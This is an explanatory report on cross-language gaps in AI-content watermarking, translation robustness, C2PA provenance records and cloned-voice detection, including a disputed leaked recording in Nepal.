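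Nemecek and colleagues suggest that detection fell because the tuned models' answers had higher entropy. But by the mechanism above, higher entropy should make a watermark stronger, because the model has more choice. Detection more likely fell because the tuned models had fewer plausible options at each step. Fernandez and colleagues found that tuned Gemma 3 models wrote very predictable text that almost never carried a strong watermark. In the audit, the tuned Gemma model had the lowest detection rate of the three for five of the six watermarks.

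#### A misplaced threshold or a weak signal

A detector can miss watermarked text because the signal is weak or because the threshold is too high, and AUC helps tell the two apart.

Unigram with the base Gemma model was the combination mentioned earlier that had a high AUC but a detection rate of zero. The model sometimes switched to a different language from the prompt's, and these texts raised the shared threshold to 14.14. When Nemecek and colleagues removed them, the threshold fell to 4.53 and the detection rate rose to 98.7%.

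Removing stray texts didn't help XSIR with the base Qwen model. With one threshold for all languages, the detector caught 82% of watermarked texts in Hindi but only 17% in English. Separate thresholds for each language raised the average from 21.5% to 79.4%. The rate for Hindi fell to about 53%, but the rates for nearly all other languages rose.

Thresholds do not seem to explain most of the fall in detection with tuned models. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, separate thresholds raised KGW's average detection rate by only 0.6 to 3.4 points and made a large difference only for Unigram and for XSIR with Qwen. They call this fall mostly a threshold problem too, because AUC stayed above 0.5 in 197 of 198 cases, but that shows only that some signal remains, not that it is strong enough to catch most marked texts while flagging only 1% of unmarked ones. Allowing a 5% false-positive rate raised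 detection for KGW with Qwen from 68.9% to 86.0%, but produced about five times as many false flags.

#### Which languages did worse

Watermark detection wasn't always best in English. With the tuned Mistral model, English had the lowest detection rate for EXPEdit, and French or Spanish had the lowest for the other five watermarks. The worst language changed with the watermark and the model, so a company would need to test the exact combination it uses.

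Related languages tended to have similar results. Where detection rates differed noticeably between languages, differences between language families accounted for 89% of the variation with base models and 88% with tuned ones. This was statistically significantly more than the roughly 70% expected by chance, which is high because six of the eight families had only one language in the test. Whether a language used Latin script explained much less of the variation. Hindi was the only Indic language tested, so the results can't show whether Nepali would resemble it.

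For KGW, SynthID-Text and DIP with base models, the best predictor of detection was how reliably the model stayed in the language of the prompt, which accounted for 41% to 60% of the variation. Qwen stayed in Turkish only 57% of the time, and Turkish had the lowest detection rate with Qwen for all three watermarks. If models switch languages more often when prompted in Nepali or Amharic, their watermarks may be weaker there too. With tuned models, however, staying in the prompt's language explained almost none of the variation for five of the six watermarks.

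A larger model didn't solve the problem. In a small follow-up with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's base model, KGW's lowest detection rate in any language fell from 88.0% to 79.4%.

The audit used texts of 200 tokens each, which also limits what it can show about tokenization. In a language that needs more tokens per word, 200 tokens hold less content. A full essay or news article in that language would have more tokens than its English equivalent, and the extra tokens would give the detector more evidence if the model had some freedom in choosing them.

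### The cost in quality

A watermark can also make text worse, and by some measures it does more damage outside English. Nemecek and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked texts with MAUVE, a score that is 1 when two groups of texts are alike and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart. With the base Qwen model, KGW averaged 0.89 but scored 0.47 in Hindi, and Unigram averaged 0.73 but scored 0.12 in Hindi. Hindi also scored lowest on a separate measure of fluency in both cases, though by a smaller margin. English never had the lowest score on any quality measure, for any combination of watermark and model.

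Tokenization may explain part of the quality gaps between languages. The software intervenes at every token, so a sentence that takes more tokens gets more interventions. For KGW with base models, tokens per sentence accounted for 39% of the variation in MAUVE scores between languages. Unlike the detection gaps, the quality gaps didn't clearly follow language families.

Fernandez and colleagues found a similar drawback when they had a tuned Llama model rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with a watermark. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely when raised. In the table, a watermark strength of 4 means that one unmarked text in 10,000 would score as high by chance, and each additional point makes such a score ten times rarer. Similarity measures how well the rewrite kept the original meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

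| Language | Strength, temperature 1.0 | Similarity, temperature 1.0 | Strength, temperature 1.2 | Similarity, temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 0.954 | 8.1 | 0.946 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 0.940 | 20.1 | 0.921 |
| French | 2.8 | 0.937 | 19.7 | 0.911 |
| Russian | 5.0 | 0.888 | 23.7 | 0.836 |

English text generated at the higher temperature had a stronger watermark and better similarity than text in any other language at the lower temperature. The watermark may not have caused the whole gap, because the model may paraphrase Russian less well than English. Fernandez and colleagues also suspect that their similarity measure is more accurate in English.

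Studies disagree about how much SynthID-Text damages text. With base models in the audit, its average MAUVE was below 0.19, while KGW's was at least 0.85. Park and colleagues found that SynthID-Text did less damage than KGW in tuned models, changing the text's median perplexity by 0.46 on average, compared with 1.29 for KGW. The type of model explains part of the disagreement, since SynthID-Text also did much less damage to text from tuned models in the audit. But its MAUVE with those models was still only 0.07 for Arabic with Mistral and 0.24 for Turkish with Qwen. The non-distortion guarantee doesn't rule out such low scores, because it applies to each token averaged over keys, not to a whole text generated with a single key.

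Human readers may not notice such differences. Sander and colleagues ran 6,000 comparisons in five languages for TextSeal, their watermark based on Gumbel-max, and report no perceptible loss of quality. That result may not hold for other watermarks, or for languages that the underlying model writes less well.

### Watermarks that adapt to grammar

Some newer watermarks are designed to go where grammar allows the most choice of next word. LUNA, built by Park and colleagues, uses parts of speech to find these places. In English, an article and an adjective, as in "a quiet ...", are almost always followed by a noun. In Korean, a noun with an object marker could be followed by a verb, an adverb or a modifier, so the model has more choice.

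LUNA measured how much choice the grammar leaves, using 20,000 texts per language. For each sequence of parts of speech, it divided the entropy of what comes next by the maximum possible for the options seen in those texts. The software then runs a tournament of 5 rounds where the grammar leaves little choice, 15 where it leaves a moderate amount and 30 where it leaves a lot. The detector works out the same number of rounds from the text, so it doesn't need the language model.

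In English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic, LUNA had an average AUC of 0.996 and changed median perplexity by only 0.045. STELA, an earlier design from 2026, uses the same kind of grammatical information to adjust a green list. It detected marked text slightly better, with an AUC of 0.998, but changed perplexity by 1.18. Park and colleagues chose the best length of grammatical context for each setting after seeing the results, which makes LUNA's change in perplexity look smaller. With one length for all settings, the change was 0.10 to 0.14. Of the eight existing watermarks in the comparison, MorphMark changed perplexity the least, by 0.425.

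TextSeal uses a small auxiliary language model, rather than grammar, to estimate how much choice there was at each token. Its detector gives tokens weights between 0.1 and 1, with lower weights where there was less choice. In the invented example above, this would reduce the influence of the 300 forced endings.

Both approaches need resources that a low-resource language may not have. LUNA needs a collection of texts and software that labels parts of speech accurately, and Park and colleagues leave low-resource languages for later work. TextSeal needs an auxiliary model that is good enough in the language to identify a forced ending. A poor model would be uncertain everywhere, even about forced endings, much like the poor scoring model in the Sinhala example of zero-shot detection.

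### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

Another kind of watermark changes the characters of a finished text, so it doesn't involve a tokenizer. Software can replace the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same but has a different code, or insert characters that take up no space on the screen. A secret key determines which changes the software makes.

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether such watermarks work more equally well across languages. It cites Mohamed and Gubri's finding that watermarks added during generation are weaker in low- and medium-resource languages, which researchers usually blame on tokenizers. The study covers 40 language varieties in 24 scripts, including Amharic and Bengali (Bangla) but not Nepali or Sinhala.

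They first calculated each language's capacity, the number of hidden bits that an average character can carry:

capacity = Σ p(c) log₂ n(c) + r log₂(k + 1)

The sum runs over the characters c of a language. p(c) is how often a character occurs and n(c) is the number of forms it can take, including the original. A letter with eight forms can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the second term, k is the number of invisible characters that are safe to insert and r, about 0.99, is the number of gaps per character.

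In English, look-alike characters provide 4.78 bits and four invisible characters provide 2.30, for a total of 7.09 after rounding. In Bengali, look-alikes provide only 1.53 bits because Bengali letters have few of them. Invisible characters provide only 1.57 bits because two of the four can change how Bengali letters join.

The researchers then measured how many characters a detector needs to catch 95% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. They repeated the test after removing invisible characters from the texts, as some programs do when users copy and paste.

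| Language | Script | Capacity (bits per character) | Characters needed | Characters needed after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 7.09 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hausa | Latin | 6.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 5.87 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 5.80 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 3.37 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 3.10 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 3.05 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
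| Lao | Lao | 3.05 | 3.9 | 93.0 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 2.14 | 5.0 | 61.7 |

Script accounted for 96% of the variation in capacity. Unicode contains many variants of Latin and Arabic letters but few of Brahmic ones. Hausa has far less digital text than Hindi but more than twice the capacity, because it uses Latin letters. Nepali would probably have a capacity similar to Hindi's, since both use Devanagari. Among the eleven languages in Latin script, capacity had no clear link to resource class, but across scripts, languages with fewer resources tended to have lower capacity (correlation 0.54, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.83).

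The gap is large in relative terms, but even 93 characters is only about a sentence. These figures are a best case because the study's detector could compare the marked text with the original. Without the original, a detector often can't identify which character a look-alike replaced, so it would need more text.

Software can remove this kind of watermark by converting look-alike characters to a standard form and deleting invisible ones, which reduced detection to roughly chance in all 40 varieties. The watermark can also be visible to readers. Many of Bengali's look-alikes come from Tirhuta, a related script that common fonts lack, so they would appear as empty boxes.

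On their own, unusual characters are also weak evidence of machine writing. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were leaving a special kind of space in long answers, which people took for a hidden watermark. OpenAI said the spaces were a side effect of training. Khmer writers separate words with an invisible space, so a teacher who treated invisible characters as proof of AI use would wrongly accuse people who were using ordinary spelling.

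## Whether a watermark survives translation

Translation usually hides a watermark from its detector. Mohamed and Gubri had a language model write watermarked English texts, then translated them into 17 other languages with Google Translate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a standard detector caught 19% of the translations. Translating the texts back into English before testing them raised this to 57%. The researchers didn't test Nepali, Sinhala or Amharic.

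### Written in Tamil or translated into Tamil

If a person asks a chatbot that adds a watermark for an article in Tamil, the software marks the Tamil tokens as the model chooses them. If the person instead asks for the article in English and pastes it into a translation tool, the software marks only the English tokens, and the translation tool chooses the Tamil tokens without the watermark key.

Detection results for text written directly in a language are a poor guide to results for text translated into it. In Nemecek and colleagues' audit of six watermarks in eleven languages, X-SIR had an AUC of at least 0.930 in every language, including Hindi, when base models wrote directly in that language. When Mohamed and Gubri translated English texts watermarked with X-SIR into Hindi, the AUC was 0.616. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

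Translating a text that has a green-list watermark replaces nearly all its tokens, so the share of green tokens falls back towards chance. Even a name or number that the translator copies unchanged may get a different colour, because a token's colour depends on the tokens before it.

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested watermarked English answers from two models after translation into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. With the standard green-list watermark, the correlation between a text's watermark strength before and after translation averaged only 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for the other. The signal survived no better in French and German, which are closer to English, than in Chinese and Japanese.

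Translation can also greatly reduce the confidence of SynthID-Text's detector, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that the watermark became harder to detect even when the text was translated into another language and back.

Translation can remove a watermark even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. A Nepali speaker might translate a question into English because the chatbot answers better in English, then translate the answer into Nepali. A study by He and colleagues tested the same steps as a deliberate attack, sending English requests through Chinese to a model that they think was stronger in Chinese. The AUC for detecting the standard green-list watermark fell to 0.61. The model's summaries also improved, and their score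 for overlap with reference summaries rose from 14.2 to 19.0.

A language model that translates a text could add its own watermark. In *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026), a watermark that two models added while translating from German into English was detected with an AUC of about 0.87. But such a watermark identifies the model that translated the text, so a report written by a person would also carry it after translation.

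### One colour for a word and its translations

Zhiwei He and colleagues designed X-SIR in 2024 to preserve the watermark through translation. A green English word stays green in French only if the French word has the same colour as the English one and the French text before it produces the same green list as the English text did.

X-SIR approximately meets the second condition by using a multilingual encoder to compute its lists from the meaning of the preceding text rather than its exact tokens.

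To meet the first condition, X-SIR uses *semantic clustering*, which groups tokens with similar meanings. It links two tokens whenever a bilingual dictionary lists them as translations of each other. All the tokens connected by these links form a cluster and share a colour. If "house" is green, so are the French "maison" and the Spanish "casa".

The original version of X-SIR covered English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. He et al. compared it with SIR, an earlier watermark that computes its lists from meaning but has no clusters. In tests with Chinese and Japanese, X-SIR raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. The gains in French and German were smaller, which they attributed to the model's vocabulary covering those languages less well.

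They also pointed out that dictionaries list whole words, so a token that is only part of a word can't be assigned to a cluster. This limit matters more in low-resource languages. The Tamil word for "house", for example, is வீடு (*vīṭu*). If the tokenizer splits it, no piece means "house", and each piece gets a colour unrelated to that of the English word.

### The test in 17 languages

Mohamed and Gubri extended X-SIR's clusters to cover all 17 languages in their test. They also built X-KGW, which adds the same kind of clusters to KGW, the standard green list. The table shows average results after translation for English texts from the model Aya-23-8B. "Caught" is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

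| Group | AUC, KGW | AUC, X-SIR | AUC, X-KGW | Caught, KGW | Caught, X-SIR | Caught, X-KGW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.732 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 31.1% |
| Medium-resource | 0.694 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 18.7% | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| Low-resource | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.739 | 15.2% | 10.9% | 22.4% |

X-SIR did worst in Tamil, where its AUC was 0.560 and it detected 4.9% of the texts. KGW, which is not designed to survive translation, had an AUC of 0.575 in Tamil. Although X-SIR usually had a higher AUC than KGW, it detected fewer texts in all 17 languages at the strict threshold.

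Mohamed and Gubri sorted the languages into three groups using MUSE, the dictionary collection that also supplied the clusters. The high-resource languages (French, German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) have MUSE dictionaries for several other languages. They split the rest, which have dictionaries only for English, by dictionary size into medium-resource (Polish, Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Korean and Japanese) and low-resource (Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Tamil). The low-resource group has the smallest dictionaries, so by definition it gave X-SIR the least material for clusters.

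The pattern also depends on the model. X-SIR's AUC in Tamil was almost the same with LLaMAX3-8B, at 0.561, but with the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B it was 0.749. The smaller model's AUC in Bengali was 0.825. Japanese had its lowest score, and the low-resource languages scored higher on average than the medium-resource ones.

The direction of translation also affects detection. When Aya generated text in Tamil and Google Translate translated it into English, X-SIR's AUC was 0.819, about the same as for the high-resource languages.

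#### How much whole-word tokens explain

Mohamed and Gubri attribute X-SIR's weakness to the tokenizer. They measured the share of each language's dictionary words that are single tokens, which was as low as 0.13%, in Hebrew. For all three models, languages with more whole-word tokens tended to have a higher AUC after translation.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Hebrew has the smallest share of whole-word tokens, but X-SIR's AUC was higher in Hebrew (0.725) than in Hindi (0.616). KGW does not use clusters, yet its average AUC was also 0.059 lower in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group, compared with a difference of 0.097 for X-SIR.

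Another of their experiments suggests that the clusters do little even in well-resourced languages. They tested the watermark in one of X-SIR's five original languages, first with that language left out of the clusters and then with it included. Including the language raised the AUC by 0.01 on average with Aya and lowered it by 0.025 with LLaMA-3.2-1B.

A newer watermark, described in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026), doesn't need dictionaries. It represents each token and the text before it as two lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then combines these with a secret key to calculate a bonus or penalty for the token. Tokens with similar meanings get similar values. This watermark had the highest detection rate after translation of those compared in the paper. Parts of words get values too, but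 a fragment of a Tamil word may have too little meaning for this to help.

### Translating the text back

Mohamed and Gubri's own remedy, STEAM, changes only the detector. It translates a text back, which often restores some of the original words and phrases, and with them part of the watermark. How much of the watermark returns depends on its design. *DenMark* (2026), for example, describes a watermark based on meaning that its detector still found in about 95% of texts after translation from English to Chinese and back.

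The detector often can't tell which language a suspect text was first written in, so STEAM tries several:

1. It translates the text into three languages picked at random from 133 candidates and calculates a watermark score for each version.
2. A statistical model uses these scores, along with data on each language's grammar and sounds, to predict which other languages would give high scores.
3. STEAM translates the text into the most promising language, updates the prediction and repeats this until it has tried 20 languages.
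4. It keeps the highest score.

With KGW as the watermark and Aya as the model, STEAM nearly closed the gap between high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Its average AUC was about 0.975 in all three groups. But it caught only 57% of texts in the high-resource group, 55% in the medium-resource group and 59% in the low-resource group. In Tamil, it caught 50.4%.

A second translation weakens the watermark. When the researchers translated the texts into one language and then another, the average AUC was 0.884 and detection fell to between 16% and 40%, depending on the languages.

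They also report an average AUC of 0.967 when the candidates exclude English, the text's original language. This would be surprising, because the tokens of a Spanish version have colours unrelated to those of the English original. The X-SIR results in the same comparison come from a setup that still included English, so the team may have removed the language of the translation instead, which would be a much easier test.

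#### False positives from keeping the highest score

Text in some languages gets high scores even without a watermark. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, one token made up 21.5% of the tokens in Mohamed and Gubri's Tamil texts. If a token this common happens to be green often, human-written Tamil will look watermarked, and a method that keeps the highest score will tend to pick Tamil.

STEAM corrects for this by replacing γ, the share of green tokens expected by chance, with a share measured separately for each language:

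z = (g − γₗT) / √(γₗ(1 − γₗ)T)

As before, g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. γₗ is the green share in 500 human-written texts in language l, under the key in use. Suppose γ is 0.25, but 31% of the tokens in human Tamil are green under that key. A human text with T = 400 would then have g of about 124 instead of the expected 100. The usual formula gives z = 24/8.66 = 2.8, above the 2.33 threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Replacing γ with γₗ = 0.31 gives z = 0.

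Even with this correction, taking the maximum of 20 attempts gives an unmarked text 20 chances to score high. If each attempt had a 1% false-positive rate and the attempts were independent, 18% of unmarked texts would cross the threshold at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require raising the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.3. The real attempts aren't independent, and STEAM searches for high scores, so anyone using it needs to set the threshold by running the whole procedure on unmarked texts. The detection rates above are for a 1% false-positive rate on the final score, so they already account for the higher threshold.

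STEAM also did worse on long texts, though more tokens should give a detector more evidence. With Aya, it caught 80% of the shortest third of texts on average but only 33% of the longest third. In Tamil, the rates were 84.0% and 19.5%. One possible cause is a small error in γₗ, because its effect on z grows with length. If the true green share were 26% instead of 25%, the error would add 0.2 to the z of an unmarked text with 100 tokens, but 0.9 to that of one with 1,600. Because detection fell with length, the average rate may overstate how well STEAM would work on a full-length article.

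#### Translators and cost

STEAM can check a text only if a translator supports its language, but the translator's quality seems to matter less. Mohamed and Gubri tried all nine combinations of Google Translate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o-mini, using one for the original translation and one for STEAM. The average AUC in German, Hindi and Hebrew stayed between 0.943 and 0.979. They believe a low-quality translator would be enough for low-resource languages, but all three services probably translate German, Hindi and Hebrew better than Amharic.

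Twenty translations of one text cost $0.06 with DeepSeek, $0.18 with GPT-5 mini and $0.22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers list Google Translate as free. A platform that used DeepSeek to check a million posts would pay about $60,000. It would also need each company's watermark key and a separate set of scores for each key.

STEAM can translate texts into Nepali, Sinhala and Amharic, which are among its 133 candidate languages, but its developers haven't shown how well it recovers a watermark from English text translated into any of the three. A test would need watermarked English texts, which are easy to generate and translate, and several hundred unmarked texts in each language to set the threshold. Human-written English isn't a safe substitute for the unmarked texts, because a machine translation of a Nepali essay may contain a different share of green tokens.

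## Signed provenance records, AI labels and checks on cloned voices

A signed provenance record works equally well in any language, but many files have no record, and a missing record doesn't show whether a file is genuine. People then have to rely on detectors. In a 2026 test of eleven public detectors for cloned voices, the worst caught 0.07% of the fake Nepali speech and the best caught 99.92%.

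### How a C2PA record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes how software makes a record. Suppose a radio station in Kathmandu publishes an interview. The station's software would take five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as when the station recorded it, which program edited it and whether AI generated any of it.
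2. It computes a *hash* of the audio, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The hash ties the record to this particular recording.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the station holds.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who owns the key.
5. It stores the record inside the audio file or in an online repository.

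The software can also add a time-stamp from an independent service, which proves that the file existed by a certain date. C2PA notes in its implementation guidance that a program can add the time-stamp later if the signing software was offline when it signed the file. That would help a reporter who records in a village without internet access.

To check the interview, a listener's app computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If all three checks pass, the listener can see who signed the file, when, and how they say they made it. If someone has cut ten seconds from the interview and kept the old record, the hashes differ and the check fails.

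The signature shows who made the statements, but not that they are true. A dishonest station could sign a cloned voice as a genuine interview, and the record would pass every check.

### Records for plain text

Photo and audio files have space for a record, but a plain text file contains only characters. C2PA's guidance suggests keeping the record for such a file in a repository. Version 2.4 of the specification also offers three ways to attach a record to the text itself, all of which an open-source library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, puts into practice:

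| Kind of text | Where the record goes |
|---|---|
| Web page | In the page's HTML code, as a script or a link |
| Structured text, such as program code | In a comment or a block at the top |
| Unstructured text, such as a social media post | In invisible characters among the visible ones |

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally set which form of the preceding character is displayed. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so each can stand for one byte of the record. A record of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a post, even if the post had only 200 characters of its own.

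Some programs strip invisible characters, so these characters may not survive copying and pasting, despite the assurance in the library's description. A reader who copies only one paragraph gets a text that no longer matches the hash. The method also breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, according to the Unicode Consortium's *embedded metadata in plain text*.

Translation causes a problem for signed records, as it does for text watermarks. A Nepali translation of a signed English article has different characters and so a different hash, which means readers can't use the English record to verify it. The translator would have to sign a new record that names the English article as its source.

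### Where language and place still matter

Many messaging and social media apps compress the files people send and remove the data attached to them, so a signed recording can lose its provenance record the first time someone forwards it. A copy of the record may survive in a repository, but the listener's app needs another way to find it, such as a watermark in the audio.

Many files never get a provenance record. Google's Pixel 10 signs the photos it takes, but most cheap phones don't, and a small newspaper needs suitable software and a certificate before it can sign anything. In a country where few publishers sign their files, readers who learned to distrust unsigned files would distrust most honest local reporting.

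Readers may also be unable to understand a valid record if the app doesn't show it in their language. C2PA has standard codes for common facts, such as that a file came from an AI model, so developers could display these in Nepali or Amharic by translating a short list of phrases. They would have to translate free-text notes separately.

Someone listening to a phone call has no file to check. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. Seth advises hanging up and calling the person back on a saved number, which works in any language.

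### The disputed recordings in Nepal

On 12 October 2026, a recording leaked in Nepal in which a lawmaker, Khagendra Sunar, allegedly uses abusive language against a woman. Police began an internal inquiry, according to Peoples' Review's *Police begin internal inquiry into MP Sunar’s leaked audio* (2026). The Kathmandu Post's *Lawmaker Khagendra Sunar denies blackmail allegations, blames AI smear campaign* (2026) reports that Sunar called the allegations fabricated. He later sent the party a written denial, according to Online Khabar.

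The party barred Sunar from official duties within two days of the leak, before any analysis could establish whether the recording was genuine. On 25 October, its disciplinary committee was still seeking evidence and considering a technical analysis, according to The Kathmandu Post's *RSP panel to examine audio as Khagendra Sunar denies allegations of violence* (2026).

Both explanations are technically possible. *Neural Multi-Speaker Voice Cloning for Nepali in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes a system that imitates a Nepali speaker from a small amount of audio.

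Such a system makes a fake plausible, but it isn't evidence about this recording. *Can AI fake a Nepali voice convincingly?* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) points out that people in Nepal often dismiss embarrassing recordings of public figures as AI-generated. A guilty person can make that claim as easily as an innocent one.

Forensic experts can examine a recording without an AI detector that works in Nepali, though they can do more with the original file than with a copy from social media. They can look for cuts, compare the voice with known recordings and check whether the phone that supposedly made the recording still has it. Call records can show whether the two people spoke at that time.

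In 2023, another Nepali lawmaker complained to police about a recording that seemed to link her to a fraud. Setopati reported that police concluded the voice matched that of a man already in custody. A detector that correctly found no sign of AI would have made the recording look more credible, even though the voice was not hers.

Courts are also turning to forensic laboratories. *AI-Generated Voice Claim* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered a laboratory to examine a recording of an alleged extortion call after a claim that AI had generated the voice. Experts don't always reach an answer. In 2023, the human rights group WITNESS, which connects journalists with forensic specialists, helped the magazine Rest of World test two leaked recordings that a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu had called fabricated. The specialists judged one genuine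 but couldn't determine whether the other was.

A provenance record would have helped in Nepal only if someone had made it at the right time:

| What the file contains | What it would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A valid record from a voice-cloning service | The service stated that it generated the audio | Who ordered it, unless the service kept account data |
| A valid record from a phone's recording app | Nobody has altered the file since the app signed it | Whose voice it is, since someone could play a cloned voice into the microphone |
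| A record that fails the check | The file or the record changed after signing | Whether the change was an edit or ordinary compression |
| A record that a newspaper added after the leak | The newspaper had this exact copy on that date | Everything that happened to the recording earlier |
| No record | Nothing | Whether the recording is genuine |

A leaked clip of unknown origin usually has no provenance record. People who leak recordings may remove identifying data to protect themselves, and people who fake them have reason to remove it too.

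### Voice detectors in unfamiliar languages

Researchers usually measure voice detectors by their *equal error rate*. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine speech wrongly flagged equals the share of fake speech missed. A perfect detector scores 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, ran eleven public detectors on fake speech in 66 languages, including Nepali, Kazakh and Swahili but not Sinhala or Amharic. They set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate on other datasets and kept it the same for every language. The table shows the percentage of fakes that five of the detectors caught.

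| Detector | English | Hindi | Nepali | Kazakh | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93.3 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| w2v2_300 | 62.3 | 97.1 | 9.1 | 41.9 | 28.1 |
| df_arena_500 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 33.2 | 58.8 |
| res2tcn | 0.8 | 0.0 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 31.7 |
| nes2net | 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 39.5 | 2.5 |

Six of the eleven detectors caught a larger share of the fakes in Nepali than in English, and the other five caught a smaller share. For ten of the eleven, the average detection rate was higher in low-resource languages than across all 66 languages. Borodin and colleagues count a language as low-resource if Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, has less than 100 hours of scripted speech in that language.

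Some of these differences come from the software that generated the speech, since the researchers used different programs for different languages. But large gaps between languages remained when the program was the same. On speech generated by Piper, df_arena_500 caught 87.3% of the Danish fakes and 4.7% of the Nepali ones, while res2tcn caught 12.6% of the Danish and 80.9% of the Nepali.

The high scores for aasist3 don't show that it works in Nepali. The test included no genuine speech, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On the datasets that Borodin and colleagues used to set the threshold, aasist3 had an equal error rate of 41%, so it wrongly flagged about 41% of genuine speech. It may also flag most genuine Nepali speech.

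#### What helps a detector transfer

Pretraining on many languages can greatly improve the detection of fake speech. In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. The detector without multilingual pretraining had an equal error rate of 0.60% in English and 20.25% in Hindi. The one built on a multilingual speech model had rates of 0.15% in English and 0.98% in Hindi. The test was easy in one respect, because the same programs generated the fake speech for training and testing.

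The number and choice of training languages also matter. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, used Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. Across six speech models, the average error on unseen languages fell from 14.7% after training on one language to 4.1% after training on five. With one of the models, MMS, the error was 8.7% after training on two languages from the same part of Asia and 3.9% after training on one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language.

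Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of language from the detector's input. A speech model turns each clip into a list of numbers, x, which reflects the language as well as any signs of fakery. A second model produces another list, g, that identifies the language. From genuine speech, the researchers learned a matrix W that predicts x from g, then subtracted the prediction:

x′ = x − gW

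When the detector was trained on one language, using x′ instead of x lowered its average error from 14.7% to 12.4%. Adding more training languages helped more.

Voice detectors can also learn shortcuts. In *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three languages and tested them on five others. Detectors that examined each speech sound in isolation relied heavily on silences, while those that also used the surrounding sounds did much better and relied less on silences.

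A small amount of local data may be enough to improve a detector. A paper in *Odyssey 2026*, the proceedings of an ISCA speech conference, found that fine-tuning on eight hours of speech in the target language made detection more robust. Eight hours is a realistic amount to collect in Nepali or Amharic.

#### Clips from social media

Detectors that do well in the laboratory can fail on clips from online platforms. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. They tested eleven detectors, and all had an equal error rate (the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real speech) between 40% and 50%. One detector's rate was 0.15% on a standard English test and 49.4% on these clips.

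The three detectors that Li and colleagues compared by language had error rates of 34% to 46% in English and 37% to 47% in Hindi, so language can't be the main reason for their errors. Compression by the platforms and unfamiliar cloning software probably matter more. Training on the best of eight datasets lowered one detector's error rate to 27.7%.

Some of the labels in this dataset may be wrong. Li and colleagues counted some clips as fake because the words clashed with the speaker's known views, after checking them against reliable sources. That method couldn't settle a dispute like the one in Nepal, where the question is whether a politician really said something out of character.

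Even with a correct error rate, an investigator would learn little from a detector's result. If a recording is equally likely to be genuine or fake, a flag from a detector with an equal error rate of 40% raises the chance that it is fake only from 50% to 60%. A recording can also be genuine speech with a few cloned words inserted. In *HQ-MPSD* (2025), the best detector of such edits had an error rate of 0.29% in English, but every detector did considerably worse in seven languages it hadn't been trained on.

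Journalists may not be able to find out whether a detector works in their language. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a free platform at Georgetown University that checks images and audio and has people review the results, but it doesn't list the languages the audio check works in.

### Marking and labelling laws

The EU, India and China all have rules on marking AI-generated content. None sets a minimum detection rate for any language.

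| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | India's 2026 changes to its IT Rules | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, possibly later for older systems | 20 February 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden marks | Machine-readable marks on AI output | Metadata, where technically feasible | Metadata in the file |
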